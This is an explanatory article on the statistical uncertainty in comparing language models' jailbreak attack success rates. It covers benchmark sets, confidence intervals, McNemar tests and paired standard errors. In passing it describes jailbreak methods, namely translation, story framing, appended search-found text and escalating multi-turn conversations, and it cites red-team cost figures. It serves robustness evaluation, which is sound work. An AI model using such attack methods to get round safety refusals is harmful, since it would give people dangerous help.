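# Statistical uncertainty in comparisons of models' attack success rates

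## What an attack success rate measures and what a comparison claims

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions or a fraudulent email. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. To measure how well a model withstands jailbreaks, researchers apply an attack to each request in a list of harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of requests for which the attack works. When one model has a lower ASR than another, researchers and developers commonly conclude that it is more robust.

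Claims of this kind also appear when companies release models. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the new GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model. The overview mentions offline tests and a program of internal and external jailbreak testing but gives no attack success rates, and it refers readers to a longer system card. Even with the rates, a reader would need to know what they measure and how far the claim applies beyond the requests the testers happened to use.

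### From a request to a rate

The measurement starts from a harmful-behavior set, a fixed list of requests that a model ought to refuse. Each item on the list is a prompt. An attack alters the prompt, for instance by translating it, setting it inside a story or appending text that a search program has found. The model responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success for the attack. Some judges are people. The crudest automated judge looks for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. A more careful one asks a second language model how specific and convincing the help in the response is, the approach that Souly, Lu and colleagues took in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). For a set of n prompts,

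ASR = (number of prompts on which the judge records a success) / n.

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading because the rate counts the goals an attacker reaches, and a goal that takes ninety attempts still counts once (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). Studies that allow K attempts per prompt report ASR@K. The rates below are for one attempt, ASR@1, unless the text states otherwise. The rate also describes a whole set-up, never a model alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the judge, the attack settings and the model settings together.

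Five sets of harmful behaviors recur in the literature. The sizes below come from *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). The details for two of the sets come from the papers that introduced them, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024).

| Set | Harmful prompts | Composition |
|---|---|---|
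| AdvBench | 520 | Written by a language model; 24 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions |
| HarmBench | 400 | 200 standard requests, 100 about copyrighted text, 100 with a supporting context; a further 110 use images |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Six categories of harm with at least 50 prompts each |
| JBB-Behaviors | 100 | Ten categories; 55 prompts are new, the rest come from earlier sets |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100 | Includes a question about cannabis edibles that GPT-4 readily answers |

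Many papers use only part of a prompt set. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little documentation of how the prompts were chosen. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had selected to avoid duplicates. With 50 prompts, each success changes the rate by two percentage points.

The sets also overlap. Eighteen of the hundred prompts in JBB-Behaviors come from AdvBench, and so does about a tenth of StrongREJECT. A model's results on two of these sets are therefore not fully independent.

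### Three claims in one comparison

Suppose that a laboratory runs one attack on the same 100 prompts against two models. The judge records 30 successes against model A and 20 against model B, so the rates are 30% and 20%. The laboratory could now write any of three sentences:

- The attack succeeded less often against B than against A on these prompts.
- The attack would succeed less often against B than against A on new prompts of the same kind.
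- B is safer than A.

Chouldechova and colleagues call claims like these descriptive, inferential and evaluative. The descriptive claim needs no statistics, since 20 is smaller than 30. The other two go beyond the data in different ways.

Their illustration is a drug trial. Researchers assign patients at random to a new treatment or to standard care, and after three years 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. The researchers want to know the survival rates that the two treatments would produce among patients in general, and the rates in the trial are estimates of them. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand, or more plainly the target quantity. The researchers need at least a statistical test before they generalize beyond the patients in the trial.

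For jailbreaks, the paper defines the target quantity by a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests (which requests are of interest and how often each kind comes up), and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts and the attacker's access to the model. Model A's target quantity is the probability that the attack, under those conditions, succeeds by that criterion on a request drawn from that distribution. The 30% is an estimate of this probability that uses the 100 prompts in place of the distribution and the judge, which makes errors, in place of the criterion.

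Two rates can therefore be unfit for comparison however large the sample. Readers would have dismissed the trial if it had compared two-year survival under the new drug with three-year survival under standard care. Jailbreak studies make an equivalent comparison when one rate allows hundreds of attempts per prompt and the other allows one. Using more prompts would make the estimated difference more precise, but it would not remove the effect of the unequal number of attempts.

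B's target quantity may really be lower than A's without B being safer in a sense that matters, so the evaluative claim needs further support. Similarly, a drug that prolongs life may have side effects or a price that few patients can pay, so a trial of survival alone cannot show whether it is the better treatment. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a criterion, that a response contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure this without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

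Real prompt sets have milder versions of the problem. The same paper compared ten "political activities" prompts from a published jailbreak evaluation with OpenAI's usage policy. A compliant answer would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not at all for two. A model may have a low ASR on such prompts because it refuses harmless questions more often.

Beyer and colleagues define a more robust model as one from which it is harder to elicit the undesired behavior, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how to measure "harder". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures it by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The figure for Grok 4.5 was $58, for an attack that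 worked across every domain tested. The testers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

A ranking by cost may not match a ranking by ASR. A model could have a lower ASR averaged over many attacks and still be cheaper to break, if one easily found attack works on it nearly every time. FAR.AI also cautions that its result for the two strongest models does not certify that they are safe.

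### What changes when someone repeats the study

An inferential claim that B did better than A is a prediction that B would do better again if the comparison were repeated. The exact scores are unlikely to repeat. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI warns that its evaluations vary somewhat and that scores for earlier models may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Four things can change between runs of a jailbreak comparison.

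Another team working from the same usage policies would have written a different hundred prompts, some easier for the attack and some harder.

The responses can also change, because a chatbot normally picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a list of likely candidates. The same prompt may therefore get a refusal one time and compliance the next. Researchers can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely candidate. Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding in their definition of ASR. Beyer and colleagues describe it as the dominant practice in robustness research but object to it, because deployed chatbots do not usually work that way and a model that looks robust under greedy decoding may still produce harmful text for real users.

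Attacks add their own randomness. Many search partly at random or use another language model to reword the request, so a second run gives the tested model different text.

Finally, the judgments can change, because a language model acting as judge may score the same response differently on a second reading, and a different judge may apply a different standard. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack on 50 requests and three models, giving 150 cases. The attack translated each request into four languages, and a case counted as a success if any of the four responses passed, so each case allowed four attempts instead of one. A judge that searched for refusal phrases recorded 144 successes, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions recorded 4.

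More data does not reduce this last kind of uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows that error bars that ignore the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions become less trustworthy as the data grow. This happens because extra items make the estimate of one judge's results more precise without narrowing the gap between that judge and the others.

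### Which variation counts as chance

Whether a source of variation matters depends on what the claim generalizes over. In generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, researchers specify this by classifying each condition of a study as fixed or random. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, applies the theory to designs much like a jailbreak comparison. A condition is fixed if it is of interest for its own sake, and random if it is a sample from many that would have served equally well. In the running example, A and B are fixed because the laboratory wants to know only about those two models, while the prompts are normally random. If the laboratory just reruns the same prompt on the same model, it learns only about that prompt and that model.

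The standard error puts a number on the chance variation. It is the typical distance between an estimate and its target quantity that chance alone produces. Take A's 30 successes and leave attack runs and judgments aside. Three quite different models would each yield 30 successes on average:

| How the attack fares against A | Standard error, same prompts and new responses | Standard error, new prompts and new responses |
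|---|---|---|
| Always works on 30 prompts, never on the other 70 | 0 | 4.6 points |
| Works three times in four on 40 prompts, never on the other 60 | 2.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Works three times in ten on every prompt | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |

The right-hand column applies if the new prompts are drawn independently from a population with the same mix of easy and hard requests. Its entries are equal because each trial, with a new prompt and a new response, has a 30% chance of success. The middle column depends on how consistently the model responds to each prompt, which can't be estimated from a single response per prompt.

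The top row is the case of fixed prompts and deterministic outputs. If the attack text and the judge's verdicts are also fixed, a rerun gives A 30 again and B the same count as before. The comparison then has no sampling error, but the claim covers only those 100 prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another 52, both answering deterministically. On a fresh set of 100 questions, the first model's score would typically move by about five in either direction, so a lead of two is no reason to expect the second model to stay ahead.

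Sometimes an evaluator cares only about the items on the fixed list. Wang gives the example of the theory test for a driving licence, where the authorities publish the questions in advance. The closest equivalent in safety work is regression testing, in which a developer checks that old jailbreaks no longer work, as OpenAI reports doing for GPT-6 Astra. A developer who wants to know whether a patch stopped 40 known attacks doesn't need to generalise to other attacks. Most comparisons of robustness are meant to generalise beyond the list, since attackers can make requests that are not on it.

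That wider population is hard to define. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", but the harmful-behavior sets were not built that way. Mazeika and colleagues wrote theirs using four companies' acceptable-use policies as a guide, and Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the major providers' latest models refused. "New prompts of the same kind" therefore means, roughly, prompts that the same people would have written and kept by the same procedure. Requests from actual attackers may be quite different. Beyer and colleagues plausibly conclude that the true uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much higher than the standard calculation shows.

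### Intervals, p-values and significance

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Over many repetitions of the study, intervals computed the same way would contain the target quantity a stated share of the time, usually 95%. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 successes on 150 prompts give an observed rate of 50% and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The analyst has to specify what counts as a repetition. An interval that treats the prompts as random applies to new prompts, while one computed only from reruns of the same list applies only to that list, even if both are labeled "95%".

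Researchers often report a p-value for the difference between two models. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two target quantities were equal. People often misread it as the probability that the models are equally robust. A difference is statistically significant when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed beforehand, usually 0.05. In the running example, with 30 and 20 successes, the p-value depends on how many prompts succeed against one model but not the other, which can't be worked out from the totals alone.

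Significance in this sense is a poor guide to how large a difference is. A half-point difference can be significant with enough prompts, while a ten-point difference measured on 50 prompts may not be. In ordinary English, "significantly more robust" means much more robust, so a reader of a model announcement cannot tell from the word alone whether anyone ran a test. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating that they report observed rates and do not claim statistical significance for the differences.

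## Putting an interval around one model's rate

An attack that succeeds on 4 of 100 prompts has a measured ASR of 4%, but its true ASR could plausibly be 2% or 9%. Analysts commonly use one of four methods to compute a 95% interval for the true ASR. The intervals differ most when an attack rarely succeeds, as is usual for the most robust models. All four methods assume that the prompts are independent draws, that the model answers each one once and that the judge makes no errors. Real evaluations often break these assumptions, and the true uncertainty is then usually larger than the interval indicates.

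### The four methods

Let x be the number of successes, n the number of prompts and p = x/n the observed rate. The constant z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

**Normal approximation.** Most textbooks teach this interval, often under the name Wald:

p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error. For 4 successes in 100 it is 2.0 points, which gives an interval from 0.2% to 7.8%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. It also uses the observed rate in place of the true one to compute the standard error, so if the attack never succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. With one, two or three successes in 100, the lower limit is negative.

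**Wilson.** Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, computes a separate standard error for each candidate value of the target quantity. A candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 of that candidate's own standard errors. Take zero successes and a candidate of 3.7%. On 100 prompts a true rate of 3.7% has a standard error of 1.9 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.7 points, so an observed rate of 0% is only just close enough. Solving for all such candidates gives

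(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z/(n + z²)) √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)

For 4 successes this is 5.7% ± 4.1 points, or 1.6% to 9.8%. The interval extends further above the observed 4% than below it, which makes sense for a rate that cannot be negative. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) proposes a shortcut that gives nearly the same result. Adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the normal formula gives 1.3% to 10.3% here.

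The **Clopper-Pearson** method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. The lower limit is the true rate at which x or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true rate at which x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Software computes these limits as the 2.5% point of a Beta(x, n − x + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. With no successes, the lower limit is 0.

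**Beta posterior.** A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seem likely before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the rate has a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution after the test. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of this distribution to its 97.5% point. Given that prior, the rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. A confidence interval doesn't support this interpretation, although people often read it that way.

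| Successes in 100 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% | 0.03 to 3.6% |
| 4 | 0.2 to 7.8% | 1.6 to 9.8% | 1.1 to 9.9% | 1.6 to 9.8% |
| 20 | 12.2 to 27.8% | 13.3 to 28.9% | 12.7 to 29.2% | 13.3 to 28.9% |
| 30 | 21.0 to 39.0% | 21.9 to 39.6% | 21.2 to 40.0% | 21.9 to 39.6% |

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

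The coverage of a method is the share of its intervals that contain the target quantity. Measuring it requires simulated data, because the target quantities of real models are unknown. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000. They computed the intervals for every dataset and counted how many contained the true rate.

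With 100 items, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals came close to their stated coverage even on small datasets, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The bootstrap also did poorly. In this method, the analyst draws n results with replacement from the n observed ones, repeats this many times (here 10,000), and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resampled rates. Resampling can't produce an outcome that is absent from the data, so if the attack failed on all 100 prompts, every resample also contains 100 failures and the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the normal interval.

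Agresti and Coull had found much the same in 1998 by direct calculation. They too averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Prompts | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The Beta posterior did well partly because of how the main simulation was set up. The true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, and a Bayesian interval is guaranteed to have the right average coverage when its prior matches that distribution. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with other distributions, including one centered near 17%, and with fixed true rates. When the prior didn't match, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small datasets, but this problem faded fairly quickly as the datasets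 grew.

Average coverage across all true rates also hides large differences between nearby rates. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 trials the normal interval has 95.2% coverage if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. The drop occurs because successes come in whole numbers. Six successes, which occur about 4% of the time, give an interval that ends at 10.65%, so it includes 10.6% but not 10.7%.

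When the true rate is near zero, the normal interval's coverage falls well below its 92.5% average. If the true rate is 2%, an attack on 100 prompts has a 13% chance of never succeeding. The interval is then a single point at zero, which misses the true rate, so coverage cannot exceed 87%. At a true rate of 1%, coverage cannot exceed 63%. These rates are realistic for a robust model, so the average understates the problem in the cases where a developer would most like to report a low ASR.

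### When the choice of method matters

Miller, by contrast, recommends the normal formula over the bootstrap unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. His advice applies only when the number of questions is large, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for benchmarks with thousands of items. The disagreement is therefore about smaller sets, including the usual harmful-behavior sets, which have 100 to 520 prompts.

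Within that range, the number of successes matters more than the number of prompts. For 30 successes in 100, the normal and Wilson limits differ by less than a point. On 400 prompts, an ASR of 30% gives nearly the same interval by either formula, 25.5% to 34.5% by the normal and 25.7% to 34.7% by Wilson's. An ASR of 1% on the same 400 prompts gives 0.02% to 2.0% by the normal formula and 0.4% to 2.5% by Wilson's. The normal formula's lower upper limit makes the model look safer.

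Brown and colleagues show that textbook rules for when the normal interval is safe are unreliable. These rules often require the expected numbers of successes and failures to both be at least five, or at least ten. Brown and colleagues also show that a large sample helps little when the rate is very low. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592, because the interval for a single success now ends just below 0.5% and misses the true rate.

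Wilson's interval is the best default for an ASR. It needs no extra data, takes negligible computing time and is available in the Python library SciPy. The Beta posterior does about as well and suits an analyst who wants to state a probability for the target quantity and is willing to defend a prior. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" for ordinary use, but it suits a decision that requires guaranteed coverage of at least 95% at every true rate, such as when a developer must show before release that a rate is below a fixed threshold.

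Wilson's interval can perform poorly when the true rate is close to zero. With 100 prompts and a true rate just under 0.18%, its coverage falls to about 84%, because even one success moves the lower limit above the true rate. The interval then overstates the ASR, which is at least the more cautious error.

Miller recommends reporting the standard error in parentheses with each score. For a low ASR, the raw counts are more useful, because a reader can compute any of the four intervals from "4 of 100", while a reader given "4% (2.0)" is likely to compute the normal interval.

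### When no attack succeeds

If an attack's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails on all n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper 95% confidence bound of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. If an attack fails on all 100 prompts, the bound is therefore about 3%. With only 50 prompts and no successes, it is about 6%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 prompts without a success.

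The rule of three gives 3% rather than the 3.7% in Wilson's interval mainly because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, which changes the rule to about 3.7/n, as Agresti and Coull note. Either version is legitimate if the analyst chose it beforehand and says which it is.

The rule is common in medicine, where a trial may record no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless. It advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. For a jailbreak test, the equivalents are the strength of the attack and the number of prompts and attempts.

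In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) tested seven models with five-message conversations that begin innocently and end in a harmful request. None of the 500 conversations about offensive content succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reported Wilson interval is 0.0% to 0.8%. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the model as "nearly immune" to these attacks. The interval supports that description for conversations built from the same template, which all 500 followed, but it gives no upper limit for a differently worded attack.

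Even the 0.8% upper limit assumes that the 500 conversations were independent. They covered 100 categories with five topics each. If the five topics in a category always produced the same result, there would be only 100 independent results, and the upper limit would be 3.7%. Miller's clustered standard errors are meant for this kind of dependence, but they are also zero when there are no successes.

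### Why overlapping intervals do not make two models equal

For models A and B, with 30 and 20 successes on 100 prompts, the Wilson intervals are about 22% to 40% and 13% to 29%. They overlap between 22% and 29%. This overlap does not show that the difference is non-significant, and still less that the models are equally robust, though many readers would draw one of these conclusions. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the first conclusion among false readings of confidence intervals.

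Checking for overlap sets too high a bar. The standard errors of the two rates are 4.6 and 4.0 points. If the laboratory had tested the models on separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√(4.6² + 4.0²) = 6.1 points

The standard error of the difference, 6.1 points, is less than the sum of the two standard errors, 8.6 points, because one rate is seldom far too high by chance when the other is far too low. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.96 × 6.1 = 12 points, but the two normal intervals separate completely only if it exceeds 1.96 × 8.6 = 17 points. With 34 successes against A instead of 30, the p-value would be about 0.03, even though the Wilson intervals would still overlap from 25% to 29%.

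*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule of thumb for independent samples. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before the p-value reaches 0.05. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on comparing samples in ecology, reports simulation results consistent with this rule. In 10,000 comparisons of samples from populations with the same mean, the 95% intervals failed to overlap only about 0.5% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5% for an ordinary test at that level. With 84% intervals, the rate was close to 5%.

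A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equally robust. If attacks succeed on 30 out of 100 prompts for model A and 20 out of a separate 100 for model B, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 22 percentage points. The data are compatible with equal robustness and also with a success rate 22 points lower for B. To claim that the models are practically equal, a researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as three points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it, which is rarely possible with 100 prompts.

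In most jailbreak studies both models face the same prompts, and prompts that make the attack easy against one model tend to make it easy against the other. This shared variation cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the standard error of the difference may be well below 6.1 points. The models could have totals of 30 and 20 while differing on as few as 10 prompts or as many as 50, so a test of the difference needs each model's result on each prompt.

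## Testing the difference between two models on the same prompts

When a laboratory runs the same 100 prompts against models A and B, each attack succeeds against both models, neither, only A or only B. If 30 attacks succeed against A and 20 against B, this can be strong or weak evidence that B is more robust, depending on how many prompts had each of the four outcomes.

### How pairing changes the standard error

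Give each prompt a score of 1 for model A if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and call this score a. Let b be the same prompt's score for model B. The average of a − b over all prompts is the difference between the two ASRs, which is 10 points in the running example. The variance of a − b is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if prompts that succeed against one model tend to succeed against the other. For scores of 0 and 1, the terms are

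- Var(a) = pA(1 − pA), where pA is A's rate, and likewise for B
- Cov(a, b) = pAB − pA × pB, where pAB is the share of prompts that succeed against both models

Dividing the variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference.

If the laboratory had used a separate sample of prompts for each model, the covariance would be zero and the unpaired standard error would be 6.1 points. The difference of 10 points would then be 1.64 standard errors, and the p-value would be about 0.10.

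When two models are tested on the same prompts, the standard error of the difference in their attack success rates depends on how many prompts succeed against both. For example, 30 of 100 prompts might succeed against one model and 20 against the other. If the outcomes were unrelated, 6 prompts would succeed against both by chance (30% of 20%), and the standard error would be 6.1 points, the same as with separate sets of 100 prompts. If 18 prompts succeed against both, the covariance is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12 and the standard error falls to 3.6 points. If none do, the covariance is −0.06 and the standard error rises to 7.0 points.

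Miller shows that the covariance comes entirely from the prompts. Because the randomness in A's responses is independent of the randomness in B's, the scores can covary only if the same prompts tend to be easy or hard for both models. He expects the covariance to be positive even for unrelated models, and calls the gain in precision "free" because it takes no extra data. He recommends that technical reports include the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

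Some studies don't use the pairing. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for example, compares seven models on 250 prompts each with the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the two lists of outcomes as separate samples. When the covariance is positive, an unpaired test gives p-values that are too large. A significant result is therefore usually reliable, but a non-significant result might have been significant with a paired test.

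### The McNemar test

A prompt is discordant if the attack succeeds on it against one model and fails against the other. The McNemar test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the discordant prompts because the others do not favor either model. If the two target quantities are equal, the attack on each discordant prompt is as likely to have succeeded against model A as against model B.

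Suppose 12 prompts succeed only against A and 2 only against B. The chance that 14 tosses of a fair coin give two or fewer heads is (1 + 14 + 91)/16,384, or 0.0065. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives the exact McNemar p-value, 0.013. If 20 prompts succeed only against A and 10 only against B, the total successes against A and B are still 30 and 20, but the p-value is 0.10.

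The p-value does not depend on how many prompts the laboratory ran in total. If 12 prompts succeed only against one model and 2 succeed only against the other, the p-value is 0.013 whether the laboratory ran 100 prompts or 1,000. The difference in ASR, however, is ten percentage points with 100 prompts and one point with 1,000. A reader therefore needs the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

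The table covers the range of overlaps that are possible with 30 and 20 successes. The next subsection gives the formula for the intervals.

| Both | Only A | Only B | Standard error | 95% interval, points | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.4 to 16.2 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 12 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.4 to 17.3 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 4.4 | 1.0 to 18.6 | 0.041 | 0.027 |
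| 10 | 20 | 10 | 5.4 | −0.9 to 20.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 24 | 14 | 6.1 | −2.2 to 21.8 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 7.0 | −3.9 to 23.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The exact p-value is between 0.002 and 0.20, depending on how many prompts succeeded against both models. It is below 0.05 only if at least 15 of the 20 prompts that succeeded against B also succeeded against A. A paper that reports only the totals could resolve this by adding one line with the two discordant counts, which are the number of prompts that succeeded only against A and the number that succeeded only against B.

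Sometimes the totals alone are enough to tell whether the difference is significant. With 30 successes against A and 5 against B, the p-value is below 0.001 even if no prompt succeeded against both. A reader can run the test with the largest and smallest possible overlap and see whether both give the same conclusion.

The exact test's false-alarm rate is usually below the 5% allowed, because discordant prompts come in whole numbers. The last column of the table addresses this drawback. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-alarm rate of several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version instead, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its rate averaged 3.5% and stayed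 under 5% in every scenario.

The simplest version of McNemar's test divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their sum and compares the result with a normal distribution. For counts of 12 and 2, this gives 10/√14 = 2.67 and a p-value of 0.008. Fagerland and colleagues found that the test's false positive rate exceeded the nominal 5% in 29% of their scenarios, but was never higher than 5.37%. Wang shows that this test, the bootstrap over prompts and the paired standard error give nearly the same answer, so an analyst who has used one correctly gains little from adding the others.

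The choice between the exact and mid-p versions of the test can determine whether a close result is significant. If 16 prompts succeed only against A and 6 only against B, the exact p-value is 0.052 and the mid-p value is 0.035, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 0.05 level. The mid-p test is the better default, but the exact test is suitable for readers who require a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate. An analyst should choose one before seeing the data.

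The versions of the test differ most when attacks rarely succeed. With five discordant prompts, the exact p-value is 0.0625 even if all five favor the same model, so the exact test needs at least six to reach significance at the 0.05 level. If attacks succeed on 4 of 100 prompts against one model and 1 of 100 against the other, at most five prompts can be discordant, so the exact test cannot find a significant difference.

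### An interval for the difference

The usual paired interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors. With n₁ prompts that succeed only against A and n₂ only against B, the standard error is

√( ( (n₁ + n₂)/n − ((n₁ − n₂)/n)² ) / n )

This interval fails in the same way as the normal interval for a single rate. If the two models have identical outcomes on all 100 prompts, it shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies certainty that they are equally robust. An adjustment by the statisticians Douglas Bonett and Robert Price avoids this by adding one to each discordant count and two to n before applying the same formula. With no discordant prompts in 100, the adjusted interval extends about 2.7 points on either side of zero. The intervals in the table above include this adjustment.

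Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative. They suppose that each prompt has a hidden score for each model and that the attack succeeds when the score is above zero. The hidden scores for the two models are correlated. The prior treats all values of each model's ASR as equally likely and favors positive correlations, with an average of one third. The computer then

1. draws 10,000 combinations of two ASRs and a correlation from the prior,
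2. weights each combination by how probable it makes the four observed counts (both, neither, only A, only B),
3. redraws from the combinations in proportion to their weights and reports the middle 95% of the differences in ASR.

In their simulations, the paired normal interval and the bootstrap fell far short of their stated coverage on small datasets, and the Bayesian interval did much better. The main simulation, like their tests with a single model, drew its data from the distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so they repeated it with the true rates held fixed, on 3,000 datasets for each pair of rates. The paired normal and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage when the two models had equal rates, but the Bayesian interval was more reliable when the rates differed by three or eight points.

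This pattern suggests that the normal method's main weakness is in estimating the size of a real difference from few prompts, rather than in false alarms, which depend on how it behaves when the rates are equal. Bowyer and colleagues did not test the Bonett-Price adjustment, which is much easier to compute and may remove some of the Bayesian method's advantage.

A Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that A's target quantity is higher than B's. If only the totals are available, the analyst can draw separately from each model's Beta posterior, which gives a probability of about 95% for 30 and 20 successes. If the discordant counts are available, the analyst can put a uniform prior on the chance that the attack in a discordant pair succeeded against A rather than B. The probability is then 99.6% for a split of 12 and 2, and 96.5% for 20 and 10.

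### A rule of thumb when only the totals are available

Wang measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of coding, mathematics and other abilities. On most of the tests, the standard error of the difference between two models was close to that of a single model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(pA(1 − pA)/n)

In the running example, the paired standard error is 4.6 points instead of the unpaired 6.1, and the p-value is about 0.03 instead of 0.10. The example has 22 discordant prompts, split 16 to 6, which is a borderline case where the exact and mid-p tests give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

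For two models with the same rate, the rule is equivalent to a correlation of one half between their outcomes. Wang explains this with a simple statistical model in which each question has its own probability of success, shared by both models. These probabilities follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average rate, so most of them are near 0 or 1. Half of the variance in a model's outcomes comes from differences between questions, and a paired comparison cancels that half.

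Wang notes that all the data come from tests of whether an answer is correct, and that the rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance. He did not examine jailbreaks. Whether the rule holds for attacks that rarely succeed depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. At an ASR of 4%, a correlation of 0.5 means a prompt that succeeds against one model has roughly an even chance of succeeding against the other. If each model is vulnerable to a few different prompts, the true overlap could be close to zero.

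A large experiment provides some evidence about the overlap. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models (one billion parameters each) to refuse harmful requests, using the same safety data for all. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and computed how often each prompt got something other than a refusal. The correlation of these per-prompt rates, after a correction for sampling noise, was

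- 0.98 for two models built on the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training, before safety training),
- 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data,
- 0.78 for models whose pretraining data also differed.

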